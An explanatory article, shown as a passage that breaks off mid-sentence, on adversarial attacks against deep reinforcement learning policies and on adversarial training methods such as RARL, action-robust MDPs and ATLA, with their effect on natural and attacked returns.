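# Adversarial training for robust reinforcement learning and its cost to natural performance

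## What can an adversary change, and what is adversarial training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to act in an environment that returns a numerical reward for its actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such networks play video games, move simulated robots and control vehicles. Like networks that classify images, they can go from a good output to a bad one after a small, well-chosen change to the input. Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness by having an adversary, which may be a second neural network or just a calculation, disturb the agent while it learns. When there is no attack, an agent trained this way often earns less reward than one trained without an adversary.

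### The basic terms

The *state* of an environment is its condition at one moment, such as the position and speed of a robot's parts. The *observation* is what the agent receives, and the *action* is what it does in response. The *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from its observations, and here it is a neural network. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Learning algorithms usually discount it by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1 (0.99 is common), so that near rewards count for more than distant ones. Most published scores are undiscounted totals.

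The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from state s. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that algorithms that learn such values do well when the agent picks from a short list of actions, while algorithms that adjust the policy directly suit continuous actions such as motor torques. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the Q-value of every available action, and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy.

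### Robots, Atari and StarCraft

Most experiments run in simulation, and three testbeds recur. The first is a set of walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper, the simplest one relevant here, has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot. According to the *Hopper* page of Gymnasium, a software library that supplies such tasks, the policy receives 11 readings (five positions and angles, and six velocities) and sets three torques. The reward at each step is one point for staying upright plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the torso, which starts at 1.25 metres, sinks below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. A return of 3,000 therefore corresponds to a full episode at about two metres per second, while a robot that stood still to the end would get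 about 1,000.

The other robots are larger. The *MuJoCo Walker2D Environment Documentation* describes a two-dimensional, two-legged robot with six driven hinges and 17 readings. The *MuJoCo Ant Environment Documentation* describes a four-legged robot with eight hinges and 111 readings. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running robot with 17 readings.

The second testbed is Atari games. The policy receives the screen, usually as the last four frames shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, and chooses a joystick move. The game's own score measures performance.

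The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) tests teams of agents in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent with a limited field of view controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The usual score is the share of battles won.

### The first attacks

Attacks on finished deep reinforcement learning policies date from February 2017. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three learning algorithms, deep Q-learning among them, and then altered the images on their way to the policy. They borrowed the fast gradient sign method from work on image classifiers. For each pixel, the method computes whether a brighter or a darker value would pull the policy away from its preferred action,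 and it moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the image, θ stands for the network's weights, and y is the policy's output, a weighting over actions. The loss J grows as the network puts less weight on the preferred action. Its gradient with respect to x gives the direction to change each pixel to increase J, and η is the change the attacker adds to the image.

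In many cases, a disturbance of ε = 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. A change that small disappears when a computer stores the picture with the usual 256 levels of brightness, so no viewer could notice it. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and those from deep Q-learning were the most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues also computed disturbances without the victim's network, using a different policy for the same game. These still lowered the score considerably in most games, though by less. An attack with full access to the network is called a *white-box* attack, and one without it is called a *black-box* attack.

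Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, reached a similar result independently, in a submission to the same workshop.

### Four points of attack

In both of these studies, the adversary falsified the agent's observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate the danger with a car that plans its route by GPS. A wrong reading does not change the car's actual position, but it may cause the car to steer into a wall.

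An attack on *actions* comes one step later in the loop. For example, the Hopper's policy receives correct readings and orders a torque of 0.5 at the knee, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the motor delivers 0.4. An attack on *forces or dynamics* changes the physical world, such as by shoving the torso or making the foot heavier and the floor more slippery than in training. The last point of attack is *other agents*. An opponent in a two-player game can use legal moves to bring the agent into situations that its policy handles badly, without interfering with its sensors or motors.

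Wu and colleagues classify the targets slightly differently, as the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Tampering with rewards corrupts the learning process. Attacks on observations, actions, forces and other agents can all affect a policy that has finished learning, which is the situation adversarial training prepares an agent for.

Where the adversary attacks also determines what kind of problem the agent has to solve. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents that each face an adversary with a fixed strategy. If the adversary pushes the agent, the agent still observes the true state, so it has an ordinary learning problem with unusual physics. If the adversary falsifies the agent's readings, the agent has to infer the true state from unreliable evidence, which is harder,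 though remembering earlier readings can help.

### The perturbation budget

An adversary that could replace the observation with anything at all would leave the agent blind, and no training would help. Researchers therefore give it a *perturbation budget*, ε, the largest change it may make to each observed number at each step. For a true state s, the permitted observations form the set

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

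The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest difference in any single reading between the true state s and the falsified state ŝ. Mathematicians call this set an l-infinity ball. It is a square when there are two readings and a cube when there are three.

For the robots, ε applies to normalised readings. In one group of experiments, Zhang and colleagues expressed each reading in units of its standard deviation, measured in runs without attack. Their budget for the Hopper, ε = 0.075, therefore allows a shift of up to 7.5 per cent of a standard deviation. The table shows this shift for four of the eleven readings, using values and standard deviations invented for illustration.

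| Reading | True normalised value | What the adversary may show | Assumed standard deviation | Largest shift in physical units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of torso | 0.40 | 0.325 to 0.475 | 0.10 m | 7.5 mm |
| Angle of torso | −0.10 | −0.175 to −0.025 | 0.05 rad | about 0.2 degrees |
| Forward speed | 0.05 | −0.025 to 0.125 | 0.8 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Turning speed of foot hinge | 1.20 | 1.125 to 1.275 | 4 rad/s | 0.3 rad/s |

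The adversary can shift all eleven readings at once, in any combination of directions, and can choose again at each of the 1,000 steps. There are 2,048 ways to push every reading to its limit. A combination can be harmful even when each shift looks harmless on its own. A sensor with random errors of the same size would rarely produce such a combination, and almost never many times in a row.

Budgets cannot be compared directly across tasks. For one learning algorithm, Zhang and colleagues allowed a budget of 0.05 on Walker2d and 1.5 on Reacher, a simple robot arm. On Atari they allowed 1/255, which is one brightness level on an ordinary screen and about four times what Huang and colleagues had needed to halve scores. This lowered an undefended Pong policy's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest.

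The l-infinity ball is a convention, and other limits allow other attacks. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change to the image, which lets the adversary change a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, the best attack under this limit added a fake ball below the real one.

### The state-adversarial decision problem

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. To describe attacks on observations, Zhang and colleagues added one element to it and named the result the *state-adversarial MDP*, or SA-MDP. It is a list of six things:

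$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, B, R, p, \gamma)$$

𝒮 is the set of states and 𝒜 the set of actions. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving there, and γ is the discount factor. The new element, B, assigns to each state s the set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show in place of s.

At each step, the environment is in state s, and the adversary ν picks a false state ν(s) from B(s). The agent receives ν(s) and draws an action from π(a | ν(s)). The environment then transitions from s, not ν(s), because the attack doesn't change the true state. For example, the adversary can make a robot fall only by causing the policy to choose torques that make it fall. A policy that ignores its observations entirely is therefore immune to this kind of attack, though it would be useless in most tasks.

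The partially observable MDP already modeled noisy sensors by assigning a fixed probability to every possible error. An adversary's errors have no such fixed probabilities because it chooses them based on the policy it is attacking. The original analysis assumes a fairly simple adversary that looks only at the current state and does not change its method over time.

### The max-min objective

Adversarial training has a compact statement. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a pair of nested optimisation problems. With ν for the adversary it becomes

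$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{B}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi,\nu)}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The sum is the discounted return of one episode. τ is the sequence of states and actions in that episode when policy π acts under adversary ν. 𝔼 averages the return over many such episodes, because both the environment and the policy may involve chance. The inner minimum searches 𝓑, the set of all adversaries that keep within the budget, for the one that leaves the agent with the lowest average return. The outer maximum then selects the policy with the highest worst-case average return. Because the adversary chooses second and with full knowledge of the policy, a policy can't score well just because its opponent missed a weakness.

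The same formula applies whether ν acts on observations, actions or dynamics, and an opponent counts as part of the dynamics.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network on a realistic task, and the methods differ mainly in what they use instead. Some calculate a harmful disturbance at each step from the network's gradients, as the attacks of 2017 did. Others train a *learned adversary*, a second network that receives the agent's losses as its own rewards. ATLA alternates between training such an adversary and training the agent. WALL is a method for cooperating teams whose actions are attacked. A third group trains no attacker and penalises the policy for changing its output too much under disturbances within the budget.

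The strength of the attack during training has to be chosen carefully, because an agent learns nothing from attacks that are too weak or too strong. Schott and colleagues describe an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, the adversary can hide nearly everything the agent observes and the agent will still recover. If the same attack strikes on the bridge and there is no other route, the agent never gets across to collect the reward, so it has nothing to learn from.

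### Natural return, attacked return and relative loss

*Natural return* is the total reward an agent earns in an episode without attack; for teams in combat games, the natural win rate replaces it. *Attacked return* is the total under a particular attack, and it can be interpreted only if that attack is known. In their 2021 tests, Zhang and colleagues measured a natural return of 3,167 for an ordinary PPO policy controlling the Hopper robot. With an attack budget of ε = 0.075, random noise reduced the return to 2,101. An attack that searches for the largest change in the policy's action reduced it to 1,410, and a learned adversary reduced it to 636, less than the robot would have earned by standing still. All three are correct attacked returns for the same policy and budget. Even the lowest is only an upper estimate of the true worst case, because a better adversary might lower the return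 further.

Robustness is easiest to compare between tasks as a relative loss:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{natural return} - \text{attacked return}}{\text{natural return}}$$

For this Hopper policy the loss is (3,167 − 636) / 3,167, or 80 per cent. The loss can exceed 100 per cent if the score falls below zero. On the four-legged Ant, the learned adversary cut an undefended policy's score from 5,687 to −872, a loss of 115 per cent, by making the robot walk the wrong way.

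A policy can also have a low relative loss because its natural return is already poor. In the 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained one Hopper policy under a simple attack at every step, and the resulting robot could not hop. Its natural return was 6.1, about what the robot collects in its first few moments before it falls, and the strongest attack reduced that to 3.6. The relative loss is 41 per cent, half that of the undefended policy.

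## How is an agent trained against pushes and altered actions?

Pushes and altered motor commands leave the agent's observations correct. They matter even without an attacker, because real motors are imprecise and real floors differ from simulated ones. The best-known method trains a second network to push the agent.

### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

A policy trained in simulation often fails on a real robot, whose mass and friction never quite match the simulated values. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats every such difference as an extra force. A floor with more friction than expected, for example, acts like a force on the foot against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands all moderate pushes should therefore also cope with many simulator errors, and nobody has to list the errors in advance.

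In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the adversary observes the same state as the agent and applies forces to fixed points on the agent's body. It pushes the foot on Hopper, both feet on Walker2d, and the torso and both feet on HalfCheetah. The game is zero-sum, so whenever the agent receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r.

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run episodes in which both act, and update the agent to raise its return. Do this a set number of times.
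3. Hold the agent fixed. Run new episodes, and update the adversary to lower the agent's return.
4. Go back to step 2.

The walking robots went through 500 iterations. Both networks learned with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO.

The designer has to choose the adversary's maximum force, and very large forces made learning unstable. With a moderate limit, the adversary learned sensible tactics. On the inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, it pushed an already tilted pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to stay under the pole.

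Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and compared them with 50 trained with plain TRPO. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy earned a reward of 5,444 on HalfCheetah, against 5,093 for the best TRPO policy, and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d. On Hopper it earned slightly less, 3,590 against 3,614. So in 2017, adversarial training seemed to barely reduce natural performance and sometimes to improve it.

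To test changed physics, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) trained policies at the simulator's standard masses (6.36 for HalfCheetah, 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2d), then ran them with other torso masses, other friction coefficients, and combinations of the two. It reports the results as curves and heat maps. Plain policies lost much of their return when friction differed from training, and RARL policies lost less. RARL policies also did better against a new adversary trained on the finished, frozen policy. An attack trained or tuned against the defended policy, like this one, is called an *adaptive attack*.

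A later comparison was less favourable to RARL. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained it with a different learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and 20 random seeds. They scored the inverted pendulum by a penalty for tilting and drifting, so lower is better. In the worst combination of changed pole and cart masses, RARL scored 21.85 and plain DDPG scored 19.40. Under a constant sideways force stronger than any in training, they scored nearly the same, at 28.48 and 28.76. DDPG trained on randomly varied masses, with no adversary, scored 11.78 in the worst case for changed masses, though it did much worse under the force.

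### With one side fixed, the other has an ordinary problem

In step 2 the adversary's weights do not change, so its pushes are simply part of the environment. Let the fixed adversary ν choose a force w from the current state s. The agent then faces these transition probabilities and rewards:

$$P_\nu(s' \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\nu(s)}\left[P(s' \mid s,a,w)\right], \qquad R_\nu(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\nu(s)}\left[R(s,a,w)\right]$$

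Averaging over w leaves expressions that depend only on s and a, as an MDP requires. For example, if the adversary always pushes the Hopper's foot backwards in mid-air, the push acts like a headwind, and any standard algorithm can train the agent to hop against it. This holds only if the agent observes the true s and the adversary reacts only to s.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, formulate the problem of altering a fixed agent's actions as an MDP for the adversary. The adversary's actions are the disturbances, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

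Each turn is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning. The whole game is not, because every update to one network changes the other's environment.

### Why taking turns can fail

In an invented game, a robot leans left or right and the adversary pushes from the left or the right. Leaning into the push earns 1, and leaning away from it earns −1. The adversary starts by pushing from the left. The agent learns to lean left, the adversary switches to the right, the agent learns to lean right, and the adversary switches back. After these four turns, both are where they began. Each turn produced the best reply to the other side's current behavior, yet the agent still loses to the next push. Leaning each way half the time at random would average zero against either push, but alternating best replies never settle on that strategy.

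The theory behind RARL guarantees that such games have an equilibrium, a balanced pair of strategies, but not that alternating updates will find it. Pinto and colleagues avoided solving for the equilibrium directly because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of actions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Basar that found instability in RARL even for linear dynamics with a quadratic cost.

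During training, the adversary may stop improving. The agent then learns to handle only that one weak adversary and remains vulnerable to other attacks. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, calls this robust overfitting. To address it, the study drops the zero-sum rule and gives the adversary a separate reward for causing safety failures. The adversary's objective is the value of that reward minus the value of the robot's own task.

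The adversary may also learn too fast. Wu, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50,000 training steps of RARL on a simulated walker and plotted the robot's condition at each. In many of them, its torso was low and tilted, and it had almost no forward speed. An agent that spends much of its training in this state gets little experience of walking well.

### A population of adversaries

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single adversary with several. At the start of each episode, its method, RAP, picks one adversary uniformly at random to act for the whole episode. RAP updates the agent and the adversaries at the end of each training iteration, and each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it acted.

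In the leaning game, a population could hold one adversary that pushes from the left and another that pushes from the right. An agent that always leaned left would lose half its episodes, so adapting to the latest opponent would no longer help. More generally, if the agent overfits to one adversary, another can learn to exploit that. Vinitsky and colleagues expected the adversaries to become identical in a task with only one way to fail, and to diversify as the number of weaknesses grew. They did not explicitly reward the adversaries for being different.

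When an agent trains against a population of five adversaries, each adversary learns from about a fifth of the episodes. The agent maximises its average return over the population, which is a less demanding goal than maximising its return against the strongest adversary.

### Replaced actions and mixed actions

RARL's adversary applies its own forces. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) instead lets the adversary interfere with the agent's commands. It defines two versions of this interference, both with a strength α between 0 and 1.

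In the *probabilistic* version (PR-MDP), the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α:

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the agent's policy and π̄ the adversary's. In the *noisy* version (NR-MDP), the environment always executes a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$$

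Suppose α = 0.1 and knee torque ranges from −1 to 1. The agent chooses 0.5 and the adversary chooses −1. In the noisy version, the motor delivers 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35. In the probabilistic version, it delivers 0.5 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. The average is also 0.35, but the motor delivers exactly the torque the agent chose at most steps and full reverse torque at about 100 of 1,000. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to sudden shoves and the noisy one to a constant opposing force, such as extra weight.

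In the noisy version, how far the adversary can shift the torque depends on the agent's command. The adversary can shift it by up to 0.1 when the command is 0 and by up to 0.2 when the command is 1, so the agent is never guaranteed more than 0.8 of full torque.

The two versions also need different kinds of policy. In the probabilistic version, only one side's action takes effect at each step, so neither has to guess the other's action. Tessler and colleagues proved that this version always has an optimal policy without randomness. In the noisy version, the two actions combine, and the best policy may have to be random. Suppose a vehicle must get around an obstacle straight ahead, and its reward is its distance from the centre line. Steering ranges from −1 to 1, and α = 0.5. If the vehicle always steers to 1, the adversary steers to −1, the blend is 0, and the vehicle earns nothing. If it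 picks 1 or −1 by a coin toss that the adversary cannot see, it earns 0.5 on average whatever the adversary does.

For the probabilistic version, one training method prevents cycling in theory. The agent computes its best reply to the current adversary, and the adversary then moves its policy a fraction η of the way towards the action that looks worst for the agent one step ahead. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error in the value by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, that factor is 0.99, so the error shrinks by at least 1 per cent per round. The proof assumes that every best reply is exact, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

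In their MuJoCo experiments, Tessler and colleagues found that this training improved returns even without disturbances. Later tests by other groups found the opposite.

### Estimating the worst action

Nie and colleagues dispensed with the adversary network during training. In their setting, the adversary adds a disturbance δ of at most ε to each part of the action. They train a *critic*, a network that estimates Q-values, to predict the agent's return if the worst disturbance strikes at every future step. The critic learns from this target:

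$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\right]$$

The update differs from ordinary Q-learning in using the minimum. As an invented example, suppose the policy's next torque is 0.5, where the critic predicts 100, and the lowest prediction within a budget of 0.2 is 80, at a torque of 0.3. With a reward of 2 and γ = 0.99, the target is 2 + 0.99 × 80 = 81.2, instead of 101. Nie and colleagues proved that repeating this update converges to the policy's true value against its worst adversary if the calculation is exact. In practice, a gradient search of 15 to 20 steps approximates the minimum.

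The policy then learns from a mixture of this critic and an ordinary one, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Their gradients sometimes conflict. In the version built on TD3, a successor of DDPG, the program then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Without this step, the Hopper's natural return fell from 3,618 to 3,073.

The baselines were plain TD3, TD3 with random noise on its actions, and the two methods of Tessler and colleagues. Nie and colleagues attacked each finished policy with a critic newly trained on that policy, which makes the attack adaptive. The table gives natural return, then attacked return, with budgets of 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 elsewhere. For the action-robust MDPs, Nie and colleagues reported the better of the two methods in each test, so the two figures in a cell may come from different methods.

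| Task | Plain TD3 | TD3 with noise | Action-robust MDPs | Optimal-adversary-aware TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The new method scores highest in every row on both measures, but it does not make the robots safe. On Walker2d the attack still removes 75 per cent of the natural return, against 81 per cent for plain TD3, and on HalfCheetah it removes slightly more than for plain TD3 (73 against 70 per cent). The version built on PPO held up much better on the Hopper, where its return fell from 3,413 to 2,575 while plain PPO's fell from 3,180 to 1,473. The strongest attack uses the same formula as the defence, so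 a separately trained adversary network might find weaknesses that this attack misses.

Searching for the worst disturbance also slows training. On Walker2d, the new method took 5.41 hours to train, compared with 1.87 hours for plain TD3 over the same number of steps, although it matched TD3's natural return after 2.70 hours.

### Making large pushes expensive

Lee and Lee kept the adversary network and changed what it maximises. Their method, CoDRA, divides the agent's accumulated cost c by the accumulated squared size of the adversary's forces w:

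$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \|w_k\|_2^2\right]}$$

The agent tries to lower this ratio and the adversary tries to raise it. If the adversary makes all its pushes 10 per cent stronger, the denominator grows by 21 per cent, so the ratio rises only if the agent's cost grows by more than that. This discourages the adversary from simply pushing harder, but a light push at a bad moment for the agent can still raise the ratio. Using the ratio changes only the size of the agent's updates, not their direction.

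The baselines were plain DDPG, DDPG with randomised masses, DDPG with random pushes, RARL and the two action-robust methods. On a double pendulum, two linked poles on a cart, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force tested. Under a constant force of 4, its cost was 2.63, against 5.13 for RARL, the best baseline, and it fell in 8 per cent of episodes, while the baselines fell in 54 to 100 per cent. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, CoDRA fell in 78 per cent of episodes. With no disturbance, its cost was 0.08, against 0.91 for the best baseline, DDPG with random pushes.

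CoDRA did not keep this advantage on the easier single pendulum. Its cost without disturbance was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for plain DDPG and 4.24 and 8.17 for the action-robust methods, and its differences from the best baselines were within the variation between seeds. On the double pendulum, with the upper pole's mass doubled and the lower pole's halved, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the probabilistic action-robust method.

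Lee and Lee removed all adversaries before testing and never trained a new one against a finished agent. Their results measure how well the policies handle steady forces and changed masses, but not how well they handle a purposeful opponent.

### Holding back when the robot is about to fall

RACER, the method of Wu, Zhang and colleagues, addresses the robot that spends its training on the floor. It adds a risk term R(s) to the adversary's reward:

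$$r_{\text{adversary}} = -\left(r_{\text{agent}} + R(s)\right)$$

For the walker, the risk R(s) grows as the torso drops below a height of 1.2, tilts away from upright, or moves faster than a set speed. Suppose a fallen robot receives a reward of 0.1 per step. Under RARL the adversary receives −0.1, close to the best it can get. Subtracting a risk of 0.9 lowers this to −1.0, so keeping the robot down no longer gives the adversary a high reward. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also tried encouraging stronger attacks in risky states, and training became much less stable.

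RACER's other change is to penalise the squared difference between its two critics' estimates. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid optimism. Under attack, the two estimates can drift far apart. If one critic predicts 100 and the other 60, the agent learns from 60, so persistent disagreement keeps its estimates pessimistic. The benefit depends on the penalty's weight. On the walker, a weight of 0.0001 raised the average score over changed physics from 214 to 264, but a weight of 0.001 lowered it to 205.

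The baselines were plain SAC, RARL and three of RARL's successors, which add noise to the updates or gradually raise the adversary's strength. After training, Wu, Zhang and colleagues froze each adversarially trained agent and optimised an adversary against it. RACER had the highest mean on all four tasks, but there were only five seeds, so the margins are hard to trust. On the walker, RACER scored 300 ± 47 and RARL scored 258 ± 50. On a hopping robot that only had to stand, RACER scored 190 ± 191, a spread as large as the score. On the cart-pole, where the adversary's force limit was 0.005 instead of the 1.0 used on the other tasks, RACER, RARL and plain SAC all scored about 498.

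Plain SAC was tested only without attacks, so its walker score of 261 is a natural return. The comparison therefore ranks the adversarial methods but does not measure how much protection any of them adds to an ordinary agent.

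## How does ATLA train against a learned adversary?

In RARL, the agent and the adversary train in turns, and each turn is an ordinary learning problem because both observe the true state. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, also trains the two in turns, but its adversary falsifies the agent's observations. Any single observation may therefore be false, and a policy that reacts only to the latest one may have no good response.

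### A fragile network and a fragile policy

A small error in an agent's readings can do great damage for two reasons, and Zhang and colleagues designed ATLA around the difference between them. The first is that the network may be fragile. A network that plays Pong from pixels has to extract the ball's position and speed, and a slight change to the image can make it get them wrong. The second is that the policy may be fragile, since even an agent that processes its readings perfectly may follow a route that leaves no room for error.

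To isolate the policy's fragility, Zhang and colleagues built a small gridworld with no neural network. The agent moves from cell to cell and looks up the best action for each cell in a table. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Entering a trap gives a reward of −1, and the game continues. The adversary may report one of the four neighbouring cells in place of the agent's true cell.

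Without an adversary, the agent walks to the target and gets a reward of 1. Under the worst adversary, it repeatedly enters a trap and never reaches the target, so its undiscounted total reward falls without limit. This happens even though the table lists the best action for every cell.

For example, suppose there is a trap directly east of the agent, and the safe route goes one cell north and then east. The table lists "north" for the agent's own cell and "east" for the cell above. If the adversary reports the cell above, the agent moves east into the trap. The adversary then reports the cell below the trap, where the best action is to go west around it, so the agent moves west, back to its starting cell. The adversary can send the agent into the trap repeatedly this way, even though each action is right for the cell the agent observes.

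There is no network here to make smoother, so the agent needs a different policy. To learn one, it has to train against an adversary that finds such traps.

### Early training on gradient attacks

The first attempts at this used calculated attacks. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, derived their disturbances from the agent's own critic. When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, their attack raises the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value. The attack of Huang and colleagues only lowers the probability of the best action, which may leave the agent with a harmless second choice. For continuous actions, the attack looks for a false reading ŝ that makes the policy choose an action of low value. In a corrected form that Zhang and colleagues gave in 2020, it starts at the true state s and repeats this step:

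$$\hat{s}_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B(s)}\left(\hat{s}_k - \eta\, \nabla_{\hat{s}_k} Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}_k))\right)$$

The gradient shows how to change the false reading to lower the critic's estimate, η sets the step size, and Proj moves the result back inside the budget. The original version computed Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value of the action in the false state, which is the wrong quantity because the agent will carry out the action in the true state.

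Pattanaik and colleagues retrained agents under this attack after ordinary training. On two simple control tasks and on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the retrained agents earned more reward than ordinary ones across a wide range of masses, lengths and other physical parameters. Pattanaik and colleagues did not test whether the retrained agents could withstand attacks on their observations.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents under attack in 2020, with poor results. On Hopper, a PPO agent trained with half its steps under attack had a return of 42 under the strongest test attack, compared with 733 for plain PPO. With DDPG, the corresponding returns were 41 and 606. On Pong, a deep Q-learning agent trained with half its frames under attack still scored −21, no better than an undefended one.

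The critic was part of the problem. If its value estimates are inaccurate, or change sharply when the input changes slightly, its gradient does not point to a harmful disturbance. PPO poses a further difficulty because it learns only V(s) and no Q-function, so the attack has to look for a reading ŝ with a low V(ŝ), meaning one that looks like a bad situation. A robot whose reading suggests it is about to fall may take a careful step, in which case the attack fails.

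### With the agent fixed, the worst attack is an MDP

To get a stronger adversary, ATLA relies on a lemma from the 2020 paper. When the agent's policy π is fixed, the policy and the environment together form one larger environment for the adversary. As with altered actions, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP whose reward is the agent's reward negated. The adversary's action â is the false state it shows the agent, and its optimal policy is the worst possible adversary for π.

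The new transition probabilities average over the actions that the agent might choose after being shown â:

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s,\hat{a}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{a})\, p(s' \mid s,a)$$

The reward is a similar average, given that the environment has arrived in s′:

$$\hat{R}(s,\hat{a},s') = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{a})\, p(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{a})\, p(s' \mid s,a)} & \text{if } \hat{a} \in B(s) \\[2ex] C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

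Suppose a false reading makes the agent step forward with probability 0.8 and back with probability 0.2. A forward step leads to s′ half the time and earns 2, while a backward step always leads to s′ and earns −1. The environment reaches s′ with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The adversary's average reward for arriving there is −(0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1)) / 0.6 = −1.

C is a penalty for showing an observation outside the budget, and it must be large enough that the adversary never gains by exceeding the budget. If the agent's reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an adversary that respects the budget can lose at most 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in total, so any penalty above 100 per violation is enough.

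Standard results about MDPs now apply to the adversary. A worst adversary exists under mild conditions, and it does not need randomness. The return that it leaves to the agent satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

A computer can find Ṽ by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. The minimum covers the observations that the adversary may show now, and the term γṼ(s′) accounts for everything it can do later. A worst-case adversary may therefore choose a disturbance that looks harmless now to bring the agent to a state where the next one is disastrous.

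### Learning the attack in practice

In the gridworld, a program can go through every cell and every permitted report. The Hopper has 11 continuous readings and unknown transition probabilities, so no program can do this. Since the adversary's problem is an MDP, however, any reinforcement learning algorithm can look for an approximate solution. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a neural network ν with weights φ:

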